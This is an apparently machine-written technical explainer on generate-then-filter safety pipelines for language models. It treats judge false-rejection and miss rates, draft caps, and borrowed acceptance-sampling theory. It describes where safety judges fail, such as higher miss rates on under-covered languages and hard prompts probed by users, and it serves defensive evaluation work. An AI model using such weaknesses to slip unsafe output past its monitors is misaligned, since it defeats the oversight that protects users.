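# Inference-time rejection sampling as a deployed safety layer: drafts, thresholds and judge errors

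## The generate-then-filter pipeline and the vocabulary of acceptance sampling

A language model generates answers by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. A generate-then-filter pipeline holds each answer back until a judge (a second model, or sometimes a person) has checked it. If the judge rejects an answer, the pipeline can draw another, which may be harmless. Statisticians call the general technique rejection sampling. "Inference-time" means that this happens while the model is serving users and does not change its training.

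*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which a model generated continuations of a text until a toxicity classifier scored one below 0.01 or the model reached a fixed limit. If none scored below 0.01, the model returned the lowest-scoring one. By 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running safety classifiers on every request to some of its commercial assistants.

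Judges make mistakes, and a pipeline that draws a new draft after every rejection gives the judge repeated chances to make one. An operator therefore has to decide how many drafts to allow, how strict the judge should be, and how accurate it must be. Industrial statisticians worked on a similar problem in the 1940s, when armies had to decide which batches of ammunition to ship without firing every round. Most of the vocabulary for describing these decisions comes from their theory, acceptance sampling.

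### One request, step by step

Suppose a parent asks a health chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe for a small child. The generator writes a candidate answer, called a draft, which the parent does not see yet. The judge reads the draft, usually together with the question, and gives it a score, for instance an estimated probability that the draft is safe. If the score reaches a threshold, the pipeline releases the draft. Otherwise, it discards the draft and sends the same prompt back to the generator. If the pipeline reaches its draft cap, N, without an accepted draft, the parent gets the fallback. Many judges score harm instead of safety, in which case a draft passes by staying below the threshold.

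*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of this loop, designed to keep a chatbot on its subject. A large general model generates the drafts, and the judge is a small "guide" model trained only on text from the permitted subject. For each draft, the algorithm divides the text's probability under the general model by its probability under the guide, and accepts the draft if the logarithm of that ratio is at most k times the draft's length. After T rejections it returns the word "Abstained". The guide does not receive the prompt, so a hostile prompt cannot influence it. This makes it possible to guarantee that, for any prompt, the probability of releasing a particular text y of length L is at most 2^(kL) · T · G(y), where G(y) is the guide's probability for y. Doubling the number of drafts allowed therefore doubles the bound.

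Fallbacks vary. *LATTS* (2025), a method that checks a model's reasoning one step at a time, lists four: stop with a fixed reply such as "I don't know", continue with the highest-scoring rejected candidate, back up one step, or start again from scratch. The second is somewhat suspect in a safety layer because it releases a draft that the judge has just rejected, as the 2021 toxicity filter did. Anthropic instead passes the request to a weaker model. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a request that triggers the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 5, which can give a malicious user less help. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for two other models, adds that the user sees a notice of the switch and that attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning are blocked rather than sent to a second model.

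Some systems only partly fit this description. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) also accepts the first candidate that passes, but it applies this rule to each small piece of text as the model writes it rather than to whole answers. *RAIL Guard* (2026) gives the rewriting model the checks that the draft failed and the reasons, so the second draft is a revision rather than a fresh draw from the same source. The simple formulas below assume fresh draws.

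### Three designs

The simplest design, filter and refuse, draws one draft and returns the fallback if the filter rejects it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a production-grade system of this kind at Anthropic, aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial that ran alongside the live service. Filters like this often check the prompt as well as the answer. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), one configuration passed prompts with a harm score under 0.3 directly to the model and blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the filter released the model's answer only if that answer scored below 0.5.

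A second design draws a new draft after each rejection and releases the first one accepted. Emde and colleagues use this loop. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies it for programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests.

The remaining design draws a batch of drafts, discards the rejects, and releases the accepted draft that scores highest on a quality measure. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model that worked this way. The system dropped candidates below a safety threshold, ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were, with triple weight on sensible, and sent the top one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) gives the formal version, which abstains if no draft passes.

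The last two designs differ in the ranking step, which affects the success rate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that picking at random among the accepted drafts gives the same success rate as taking the first one accepted. Picking the best-scoring draft does not, because whatever the quality score favors, including some kinds of unsafe answer, is chosen more often than its share of the accepted drafts.

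### The two errors and the symbols

A judge can reject a safe draft, which is a false rejection, or accept an unsafe one, which is a miss. For example, a judge might reject 10% of safe drafts and accept 5% of unsafe ones. It might screen drafts for an ordinary prompt, where 5% of the generator's drafts are unsafe, and for a hard prompt, where 90% are.

| Symbol | Meaning | Ordinary prompt | Hard prompt |
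|---|---|---|---|
| b | unsafe rate: share of the generator's drafts for this prompt that are truly unsafe | 5% | 90% |
| α | false rejection rate: probability that the judge rejects a safe draft | 10% | 10% |
| β | miss rate: probability that the judge accepts an unsafe draft | 5% | 5% |
| A | acceptance probability of a draft: bβ + (1−b)(1−α) | 85.75% | 13.5% |
| F | released failure rate, for a pipeline that releases the first accepted draft: bβ/A | 0.29% | 33.3% |

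A draft is both unsafe and accepted with probability bβ, and both safe and accepted with probability (1−b)(1−α). A is the sum of these two probabilities, and F is the first divided by A. The judge has the same error rates in both columns, but far more of the drafts for the hard prompt are unsafe, so a third of those it accepts are unsafe.

N does not appear in the formula for F. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that the error rate among accepted outputs is the same at every cap, provided that the generator and the check stay fixed between attempts. The cap does change how often the pipeline releases anything. With N = 1, this judge sends 14% of ordinary requests to the fallback, which no commercial service would accept. A second draft cuts that to 2% and a third to 0.3%. A false rejection in a redrawing pipeline usually means one more draft, whereas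 under filter-and-refuse it denies an innocent user an answer, so the two designs can tolerate very different values of α. But on the hard prompt, a single draft produces an unsafe release for 4.5% of requests, and redrawing without a cap raises that to 33%.

The word "truly" in the definition of b refers to an answer's true safety, which Wachi and colleagues write as a function that the pipeline cannot evaluate. The pipeline has only a learned approximation of this function, and α and β measure the approximation's errors.

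The term "false positive" has two opposite meanings in the literature. Stroebl and colleagues, and Iyengar, use it for a wrong answer that passes the check, and Wachi and colleagues use it for an unsafe answer that passes. Cunningham and colleagues use it for harmless traffic that the classifier flags, as Anthropic does in its account of the biology safeguards. Both usages make sense, since a verifier looks for good answers and a safety classifier looks for bad ones. But a low false positive rate indicates better safety in the first group of papers and less user annoyance in the second. The terms "false rejection" and "miss" avoid the ambiguity. The symbols clash as well. Wachi and colleagues use b for the threshold, and quality-control textbooks use α and β for the risks of a whole sampling plan and N for the size of a batch.

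### Acceptance sampling

*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits Harold Dodge and Harry Romig with popularizing the method, which the US military first applied to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military could not test every bullet and still have any to ship, but testing none risked discovering the duds in battle. Dodge proposed testing a random sample and using the result to decide what to do with the whole batch.

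The batch is called a lot. In a simple plan, the inspector checks a sample of n items and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective, where c is called the acceptance number. Buyer and seller also agree on two quality levels. The acceptable quality level is a defect rate that the buyer can tolerate, and the rejectable quality level is one that the buyer wants to reject. Because a sample can mislead in either direction, the plan may reject a lot of acceptable quality, with a probability called the producer's risk, or accept a lot of rejectable quality, with a probability called the consumer's risk. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10%, respectively, as the customary values for these risks. European Union law on measuring instruments sets the two quality levels at 1% and 7% defective, and *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) argues that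 it would be more reasonable for the contract to hold both risks below 5%.

An operating characteristic curve plots the probability that a plan accepts a lot against the lot's true defect rate. One example in *Attribute Sampling Plans* inspects 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if it finds three defects or fewer. With 1% of the lot defective, the plan accepts 96.6% of the time. The same formula gives about 73% at 2% defective, about 41% at 3%, and 7.8% at 5%. If 1% is the acceptable level and 5% the rejectable one, the producer's risk is 3.4% and the consumer's risk 7.8%. An ideal curve would drop from certain acceptance to certain rejection at a single defect rate, but a steeper curve requires a larger sample. In another of the chapter's examples, with lots of 500, a plan that separates 5% from 15% defective needs a sample of 51, and lowering the rejectable level to 8% raises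 the sample to 226.

The same plans can also be used to protect different parties. The military tables emphasized the acceptable quality level, and therefore the supplier's risk. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) adopted those plans for reactor work and kept the curves, but told engineers to choose among them by the purchaser's risk on each individual lot. That is surely the better model for a safety layer, which should protect the person who would receive a bad item.

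Average outgoing quality is the long-run defect rate of goods leaving inspection. In the classic scheme, inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. For lots of 2,000, a sample of 50 and an acceptance number of 2, goods that arrive 1% defective leave about 1% defective. The outgoing rate peaks at about 2.7%, when roughly 4.5% of incoming goods are defective, then falls because more lots are rejected and fully inspected. Goods that arrive 10% defective leave about 1.1% defective.

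### Where the theory applies, and where it strains

Judging every draft is 100% inspection, or screening, by an inspector who makes mistakes, rather than sampling in this sense. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission recommended screening for critical features that are inexpensive to check without damage, and wrote that where a defective unit would have serious, unacceptable consequences, "only 100 percent (or more) inspection is appropriate". Drafts fit this description well because reading them does not use them up. A single judgment also has an operating characteristic curve, which is A plotted against b. For the judge in the table, the curve is a straight line from 90% acceptance when no drafts are unsafe to 5% when all of them are, which is far from the ideal drop.

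In lot sampling, an operator can treat a day's released answers as a lot, carefully review a random sample, and use the number of unsafe answers to decide whether to keep running the pipeline unchanged. The 134-item plan would not be sensitive enough for this. At the ordinary-prompt failure rate of 0.29%, a lot of 1,000 answers contains about three unsafe ones, and a plan that allows three in the sample would pass nearly every such lot.

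The factory analogy is imperfect in several ways. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission required each lot to contain one type of product, made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time. Drafts for a single prompt may meet that standard, but they are not a random sample of the service's output, because b varies so much between prompts. Iyengar measured how much success rates vary between math problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged a 27% success rate per try. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries each would have solved 96% of them, but they solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

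The same thing happens with safety. Suppose 1% of prompts are hard and the rest are ordinary. The average unsafe rate is then 5.85%, and putting that average into the formula gives F = 0.34%. But if the pipeline redraws until every request gets an answer, the real figure is 0.62%, and more than half of the unsafe answers come from the hard prompts.

A factory replaces a defective part with one known to be good, but the pipeline replaces a rejected draft with another from the same generator, which on a hard prompt is probably unsafe too. F therefore keeps rising with b instead of peaking and then falling, and it reaches 100% when every draft is unsafe and the judge still passes an occasional one.

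Users choose their own prompts, and some look for hard ones, whereas a bullet factory does not tailor its product to the inspector's weaknesses. Even without malice, two groups of users can see quite different failure rates from the same system. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that more observations reduce sampling error but do not correct for an unrepresentative mix of prompts or a biased judge. An F measured on one month's traffic therefore holds for the next month only if people keep asking the same sorts of questions.

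## Judge errors and how to measure them

The worked example uses assumed values for the judge's false rejection rate and miss rate, but operators of a real judge have to measure both. The miss rate is harder to measure because a missed draft looks like any other released answer until a person reads it closely. Quality engineers had the same problem with human inspectors, and by the 1970s they had worked out most of the arithmetic.

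### What inspection errors do to a sampling plan

Textbook sampling plans assume that the inspector recognizes every defect. Collins, Case and Bennett dropped that assumption in a 1973 paper. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, apply the same error rates to a plan that takes 150 items from a lot of 4,000 and accepts the lot if the inspector flags five or fewer. The inspector wrongly flags 1% of good items and misses 15% of defective ones. If p is the true defect rate, the share of items that the inspector flags is

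p′ = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

The first term counts the defects the inspector catches, and the second counts the good items the inspector flags by mistake. Engineers call p′ the apparent defect rate, and the plan accepts or rejects lots as if p′ were the true rate.

Putting p′ into the usual binomial formula shows how much each kind of error matters. With a perfect inspector, the plan rejects 8% of lots that are 2% defective. If the inspector also flags 1% of good items, it rejects 29% of them. Misses hurt the buyer because the plan accepts more bad lots. It accepts 11% of lots that are 6% defective if the inspector is perfect, and 22% if the inspector misses 15% of defects. A 1% error on good items does at least as much damage as a 15% error on bad ones, because nearly all the items are good. The two errors can also offset each other. With both present, a lot that is 6% defective appears to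 be 6.04% defective, so the plan accepts about as many of these lots as its designer intended, even though the inspector misses 15% of the defects.

A defective item can leave the factory because the inspector missed it in the sample, because it was in the unsampled part of an accepted lot, or because the inspector missed it while checking a rejected lot in full. A perfect inspector would prevent the first and third. If inspectors discard whatever they flag, a fully checked lot leaves with a defect rate of pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)(1 − α)), which is the pipeline's released failure rate F with p in place of b. Khan and Duffuaa find that misses raise the outgoing defect rate at every level of incoming quality. False alarms lower it by sending more lots to full inspection, but inspectors then have to check far more items. In 1975 Case, Bennett and Schmidt derived separate outgoing-quality formulas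 for nine rectification policies, which are rules for handling lots and items that fail. Operators should check what a formula assumes about replacements before using it.

The 15% miss rate was not a pessimistic choice. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for human visual inspection and about 0.1% as the minimum for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. It also reports that misses are much more common than false alarms.

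### Inspectors who see few defects

These formulas treat α and β as fixed. Harris tested that assumption in a 1968 experiment described in Gurley (1971), *Effects of a Varying Environment on the Performance of an Inspection Task*. Harris randomly divided 80 inspectors into four groups of 20 and gave each group items with a different defect rate (16%, 4%, 1% or 0.25%). The inspectors did not know how many defects to expect, but they could ask about doubtful items and take as long as they liked. The share of defects they found fell slightly as the defect rate dropped from 16% to 1%, then very sharply from 1% to 0.25%. False reports also rose steeply as defects became rarer. Harris probably counted them as a share of all reports, in which case part of the rise would occur even if the inspectors' error rates stayed the same, because there were fewer true defects to report.

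*Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) reviews a dispute over what happened to the inspectors. Signal detection theory distinguishes how well an inspector can tell good items from bad (sensitivity) from how much evidence the inspector requires before flagging an item as bad (the criterion). Baker and Schuck reanalyzed Harris's data in 1975 and found no significant change in sensitivity, so they denied that accuracy had changed. Embrey thinks both sides were right in their own terms, but he faults Baker and Schuck for not checking the assumptions behind their model. In his view, the inspectors had adopted a criterion that suited the defect rate. Other evidence is mixed. Fox and Haslegrave found that inspectors caught a larger share of faulty screws when faults were more common, but only when the screws weren't moving on a conveyor.

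A classifier with a fixed threshold does not have this problem, because earlier drafts do not affect how it scores the current one. It would score zero on the "lability" scale in *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995), where one means that the inspector fully adjusts to the defect rate and the costs of error. The classifier's error rates can still differ between ordinary and hard prompts, because the drafts differ. Harris's result applies most directly to the people who label drafts so that an operator can estimate α and β.

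### From the flag rate to the true rate

In a pipeline, p′ is the share of drafts that the judge rejects, 1 − A, and an operator can read it straight from the logs. The more useful number is p, the true unsafe rate across all the drafts, which is the average of b over the prompts. Rearranging the formula gives

p = (p′ − α) / (1 − α − β)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the judge must do better than random guessing, which here means α + β < 1.

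Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers (α) and misses 20% of unsafe ones (β). If it flags 3% of all answers, the true unsafe rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02 − 0.20), or about 1.3%, which is less than half the flag rate. In 10,000 answers, about 128 are unsafe. The judge catches about 103 of these and also flags about 197 safe answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on how common failures are. The two errors cancel when the true unsafe rate p equals α/(α + β), which is about 9% for this judge. The flag rate overstates the true rate when p is below that level and understates it when p is above.

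The correction needs values for α and β, and when harm is rare, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on α. The table shows the corrected rate for the same 3% flag rate under slightly different assumptions about the judge.

| | β = 10% | β = 20% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| α = 2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| α = 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tripling the miss rate changes the estimate by about a third. Lowering the false-alarm rate α by one percentage point doubles the estimate, while raising it by one point, to 3%, reduces the estimate to zero, because false alarms alone would then account for every flag.

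Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that makes the imbalance explicit. If the judge has scored n answers, and people have labeled m₁ safe and m₀ unsafe answers separately in order to estimate α and β, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p′(1 − p′)/n + (1 − p)² α(1 − α)/m₁ + p² β(1 − β)/m₀ ] / (1 − α − β)²

The uncertainty in β is multiplied by p², which is tiny, and the uncertainty in α by (1 − p)², which is nearly 1. With 100,000 scored answers and 500 labels of each kind, the α term in the example is about 700 times the β term, and the 95% interval for the true unsafe rate runs from 0 to 2.8%. Scoring more answers would hardly narrow the interval. Getting it down to half a percentage point either way would take about 5,200 labeled safe answers. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot sample, with perhaps ten answers of each type, and then splitting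 the remaining labels unevenly. For this judge, the best split for estimating p is about 27 safe answers to each unsafe one, although that split gives a poor estimate of β.

At very low flag rates, the correction fails. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge of AI agents that handled transactions for customers flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With p′ = 0, the corrected rate is zero or negative for any α, so the correction recovers none of the 23. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decides whether two reviewers have made similar points about a scientific paper, and sets the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate is below the judge's 3.2% false alarm rate. That is reasonable, but for a safety team such a zero would mean only that there were too few flags to tell whether there was harm.

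The correction also assumes that α and β are the same in the labeled set and in live traffic. Lee and colleagues show that their estimator, unlike some rival methods, stays unbiased when the proportion of unsafe answers differs between the two. It becomes biased if the unsafe answers in live traffic are harder to recognize. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one set of labels can be reused to evaluate several generators only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. It also warns that the estimate becomes unstable when 1 − α − β is small.

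### Error rates of current judges

Measured error rates for automated judges vary widely. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares three filters on the same kind of material: a conventional machine-learning classifier, a general model given no training examples for the task, and the purpose-built guard the paper is named after. The confidence intervals in the table use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

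| Filter | Safe items flagged | 95% interval | Violations missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, no task training | 85 of 238 (36%) | 30–42% | 57 of 369 (15%) | 12–19% |
| Conventional classifier | 14 of 238 (5.9%) | 3.5–9.6% | 14 of 397 (3.5%) | 2.1–5.8% |
| Purpose-built guard | 1 of 238 (0.4%) | 0.1–2.3% | 6 of 369 (1.6%) | 0.7–3.5% |

The purpose-built guard is clearly much better than the untrained model on this test. Its absolute performance is less clear, because one false alarm in 238 is compatible with a true rate five times as high. The test items also came from the domain the developers built the guard for, which tends to inflate its results.

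Error rates can differ considerably even between similar datasets. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail wrongly flagged an average of 11.3% of the safe items in one legal test set, Cal Bar, and 5.5% in another, Florida Bar. Within Cal Bar, its rate ranged from zero in some risk categories to 23% in one. The category rates differ in steps of three or four percentage points, which suggests that each category had only 25 or 30 safe items, so some of the spread is probably chance. LLM Guard flagged no safe items in either set, but a filter that never flags anything would get the same score, so a false rejection rate means little without the miss rate.

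Judges can do far worse in production. The judge in *Catching One in Five*, which looked for botched transactions rather than dangerous answers, detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. The paper warns against treating the missed share, near 80%, as a per-message miss rate, because it counts types of defect rather than individual messages. A team that relied on the judge's reports alone would have had no reason to suspect that it was missing so many.

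The flag rate of a deployed safety classifier is enough to give an upper bound on α. The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues described flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Since p′ is at least (1 − p)α, the classifier cannot have flagged much more than 0.05% of harmless traffic, even if every flag was a mistake. That is hundreds of times lower than the untrained model's rate in the table. The flag rate does not bound β, because a classifier that missed almost everything would also flag very little.

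A judge's measured miss rate depends on the mix of languages and writing styles it is tested on, just as it depends on the dataset. Suppose a judge misses 2% of unsafe drafts in English and 30% of those in a language that its training data barely covered. If 95% of the unsafe drafts in a test set are in English and the rest are in the other language, its miss rate is 3.4%. On a service where 40% of the unsafe drafts are in the other language, the same judge misses 13%. Slang, verse, computer code and long fictional passages could have the same effect, so an operator needs a separate miss rate for each large group of drafts and an estimate of how common each group is in live traffic.

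### Estimating the miss rate of a real pipeline

To estimate β, an operator needs unsafe drafts, preferably from the generator in use. Collecting them from random traffic is slow. At an unsafe rate of 1.3%, reviewers would have to read about 23,000 drafts to find 300 unsafe ones, and at 0.1%, 300,000. The usual remedy is enrichment, which means deliberately overrepresenting unsafe drafts in the test set. These can come from hard prompts, user complaints, or testers who try to provoke harmful answers. A test set drawn only from the judge's own rejections would give a miss rate of zero, because the judge has already caught every draft in it.

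If a judge misses none of 300 unsafe drafts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, because a judge with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after zero misses is three divided by the number of unsafe drafts, so supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 unsafe drafts with no misses. With 15 misses in 300, the estimated miss rate is 5%, as in the worked example, and the 95% interval is about 3% to 8%. On the hard prompt, that range gives a released failure rate of 23% to 45%.

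These intervals assume 300 independent drafts, but redrawing pipelines tend to produce many near-duplicates. If the 300 unsafe drafts come from ten hard prompts, a judge that misses one answer to a prompt will probably miss others like it. The usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of drafts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between judgments on the same prompt. With k = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the 300 drafts give about as much information as 44 independent ones, and a run with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles the same problem by simulation. It resamples whole papers rather than individual pairs of comments, along with the judge's measured error rates, and takes the middle 95% of 10,000 corrected estimates as its interval. An operator could do the same with prompts in place of papers.

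An enriched set also has a different mix of drafts from live traffic, so its results need reweighting to match. If the groups are known, the overall miss rate is the average of the groups' miss rates, weighted by each group's share of the unsafe drafts in live traffic. But an operator may not know those shares, or may not have thought of every group.

Sampling the live output avoids both problems. In a study that Embrey recounts, Drury and Addison (1973) looked at a glassworks where inspectors checked every television tube and special examiners rechecked samples of both the accepted and the rejected tubes. Drury and Addison could calculate both error rates and the true defect rate from the share of tubes accepted and the examiners' findings in each sample.

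The same calculation works for drafts. Of 100,000 drafts from the service in the earlier example, the judge rejects 3,000. Reviewers read one in five of the rejected drafts and find 205 of the 600 unsafe. They read one in ten of the 97,000 accepted drafts and find 26 unsafe. Each unsafe draft they find stands for five if it was rejected and ten if it was accepted, so the judge missed an estimated 260 of 1,285 unsafe drafts, or 20%. Without this weighting, dividing 26 by the 231 unsafe drafts found would put the miss rate at 11%.

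Reviewers can measure α with relatively little labeling by sampling the rejected drafts. Of the 600 they labeled, 395 were safe, which implies about 1,975 false rejections in total and puts α between about 1.9% and 2.1%. Labeling 500 random safe drafts would have left it anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Measuring β takes more work. Reviewers read 9,700 accepted drafts to find 26 misses, and chance variation in that count alone leaves β between roughly 14% and 27%. They can save some effort by reading a larger share of the drafts that scored close to the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and weighting the results accordingly. They still have to read some of the drafts that the judge scored as very safe. If they read one in a thousand of those, each miss they find represents a thousand, and the interval for β should reflect that.

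### How far to trust the human labels

All these estimates treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. Industrial experience suggests that this is optimistic. Embrey cites a 1942 report in which some fabric inspectors rejected 53% of the product and others in the same group rejected 13%. Nobody had told some of them that the specification allowed a tolerance of three millimeters. In another of his cases, an inspector of steel hooks rejected many good ones over a surface blemish that she should have ignored. In a 1971 study, radiologists who disagreed about X-rays differed mainly in how much evidence they wanted before reporting something, not in how well they could see it.

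Two careful people can read the same answer about painkiller doses and disagree about whether it is unsafe. Much of such disagreement is about where to draw the line. Safety labels are therefore likely to need a written policy with examples, which would presumably remove a good part of the disagreement. Until someone decides which answers count as unsafe, the judge has no definite miss rate to measure.

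Small labeling errors distort the estimated miss rate most when they occur among accepted drafts. Suppose the reviewers in the example catch every unsafe draft but also mislabel 1% of safe drafts as unsafe. Among the 9,700 accepted drafts, they would report 123 misses instead of 26, and the estimated miss rate would rise from 20% to 54%. α had the same effect on the corrected unsafe rate, but here the errors are the reviewers' rather than the judge's. To correct them, a second person only has to reread the 123 reported misses.

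Unsafe drafts that the reviewers overlook are harder to deal with, because a second look at the reported misses will not find them. Only about 0.27% of the accepted drafts in the example are unsafe, almost exactly the rate at which Harris's inspectors did worst. One remedy is to mix drafts already known to be unsafe into the reviewers' queue. Wilkinson proposed such artificial signals in 1964 to keep observers alert, and an operator can also use them to measure what share of unsafe drafts each reviewer catches. Embrey cautions that they also increase false alarms, which makes the second reading more important. The operator should not measure reviewers only while a supervisor is watching. In a 1953 experiment that Gurley describes, people searching a roll of film for slightly oversized holes missed 39 when alone and 16 when the experimenter was in the room.

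The number of reviewers matters as well as the number of drafts. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), by W. Edwards Deming, considers inspectors who each check 51 items. If each inspector's results have a correlation of 0.04 with one another, the variance of the estimated defect rate is three times what it would be if a different inspector had checked each item. At the same correlation, the variance would increase far more with three reviewers who each check 3,000 drafts, and the operator would get a more precise estimate by spreading the same drafts over thirty reviewers.

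## How many drafts to allow per request

A judge's two error rates apply to a single draft. The draft cap, N, limits how many drafts the judge may evaluate for one request, and so how many chances there are for an unsafe draft to pass. Raising the cap adds almost no risk on an ordinary prompt but a lot on a hard one, and the kind of prompt is unknown at the start. Each rejection gives some evidence of which kind it is, enough to choose a reasonable cap.

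### The first accepted draft

Suppose the drafts for one prompt are independent draws from the same generator and share the same α and β. Each draft has probability bβ of being both unsafe and accepted, and probability 1 − A of being rejected by the judge.

The pipeline reaches draft k only if the judge has rejected the k − 1 drafts before it, which happens with probability (1 − A)^(k−1). Draft k therefore becomes an unsafe release with probability (1 − A)^(k−1) · bβ. Adding this up over the first N drafts gives U, the probability that a request ends in an unsafe release:

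U = bβ · [1 − (1 − A)^N] / A

The formula for a safe release replaces bβ with (1 − b)(1 − α). The user gets the fallback with probability (1 − A)^N and an answer, safe or unsafe, with probability 1 − (1 − A)^N. Dividing U by the probability of an answer gives the released failure rate, F = bβ/A, which doesn't depend on N. Iyengar proves the corresponding formula for correct answers instead of unsafe ones and extends it to pipelines that draw from several generators.

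F does not depend on the cap because every draft that passes has passed one check, whether it is the first or the tenth. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise separates repeated sampling of new candidates, which it classes as a search policy, from repeated checks of one candidate.

Without a cap, the average number of drafts is 1/A, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. The average is 1.17 drafts for the ordinary prompt and 7.4 for the hard one. With a cap, it is [1 − (1 − A)^N]/A, so U is bβ times the average number of drafts. On the hard prompt, every draft the pipeline draws carries the same 4.5% risk of an unsafe release.

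*Odds Law* (2026) gives a quicker way to calculate F. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is safe by a fixed number, the judge's acceptance rate for safe drafts divided by its acceptance rate for unsafe ones. In the worked example, that number is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The ordinary prompt starts at 19 safe drafts to 1 unsafe and ends at 342 to 1, which is an F of 0.29%. The hard prompt starts at 1 to 9 and ends at 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so a third of the accepted answers are unsafe. Getting F down to 1% on the hard prompt would take a multiplier of 891. At the same false rejection rate, the judge would need a miss rate of about 0.1%, roughly a fiftieth of its current rate, and no choice of N can substitute for that improvement.

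### What the cap changes

The cap affects how often each outcome occurs. The table follows the hard prompt.

| Draft cap N | Unsafe release | Safe release | Fallback | Average drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 86.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8.4% | 16.8% | 74.8% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 11.8% | 23.5% | 64.7% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 17.2% | 34.4% | 48.4% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 23.5% | 5.7 |
| No cap | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 7.4 |

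Every row has two safe releases for every unsafe one. An operator who monitors only the share of released answers that are unsafe would see no difference between a cap of one and a cap of ten on this prompt, although the cap of ten produces almost six times as many unsafe answers per request. Both numbers are worth tracking, but harm to users rises with the number of unsafe answers per request.

On the ordinary prompt, the cap hardly matters for safety. Unsafe releases rise from 0.25% of requests with one draft to 0.29% with no cap. With a cap of three, even if the judge rejected 30% of safe drafts, fewer than 4% of ordinary requests would go to the fallback. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes a similar point about problems with many candidate solutions: a judge can reject some good ones as long as those it accepts are reliable.

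Real traffic contains both kinds of prompt. If 1% of 100,000 requests are hard, allowing one draft per request produces about 293 unsafe answers, only 45 of them from hard prompts. Allowing unlimited redraws raises the total to 622, the same 0.62% as in the earlier example, and nearly all of the increase comes from the hard prompts.

Each extra draft also helps fewer ordinary requests. Raising the cap from one to two saves about 12,100 of them from the fallback and adds 74 unsafe answers. A third draft saves 1,720 and adds 39, a fourth saves 250 and adds 30, and a fifth saves only 35 and adds 25. By then, almost all the prompts that still need drafts are hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds a similar effect when a model's own solutions are selected as training data. The share of wrong solutions among those that pass does not formally depend on the sampling budget, but a large budget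 lets in more solutions to problems the model rarely solves, and those solutions are the most likely to be wrong.

### What a run of rejections implies

The judge rejects 14.25% of the drafts for an ordinary prompt and 86.5% of those for a hard one. Each rejection therefore multiplies the odds that the prompt is hard by 0.865/0.1425, or about 6.1. If 1% of prompts are hard, the odds start at 1 to 99, and after k rejections they are

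(1/99) × 6.07^k

The table converts these odds into probabilities and adds what they imply for the next draft.

| Rejections so far | Chance that the prompt is hard | If the next draft passes, chance that it is unsafe | Safe releases per unsafe one from the next draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.34% | 290 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.61% | 164 |
| 2 | 27% | 2.1% | 46 |
| 3 | 69% | 9.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 93% | 23% | 3.4 |
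| 5 | 99% | 31% | 2.2 |

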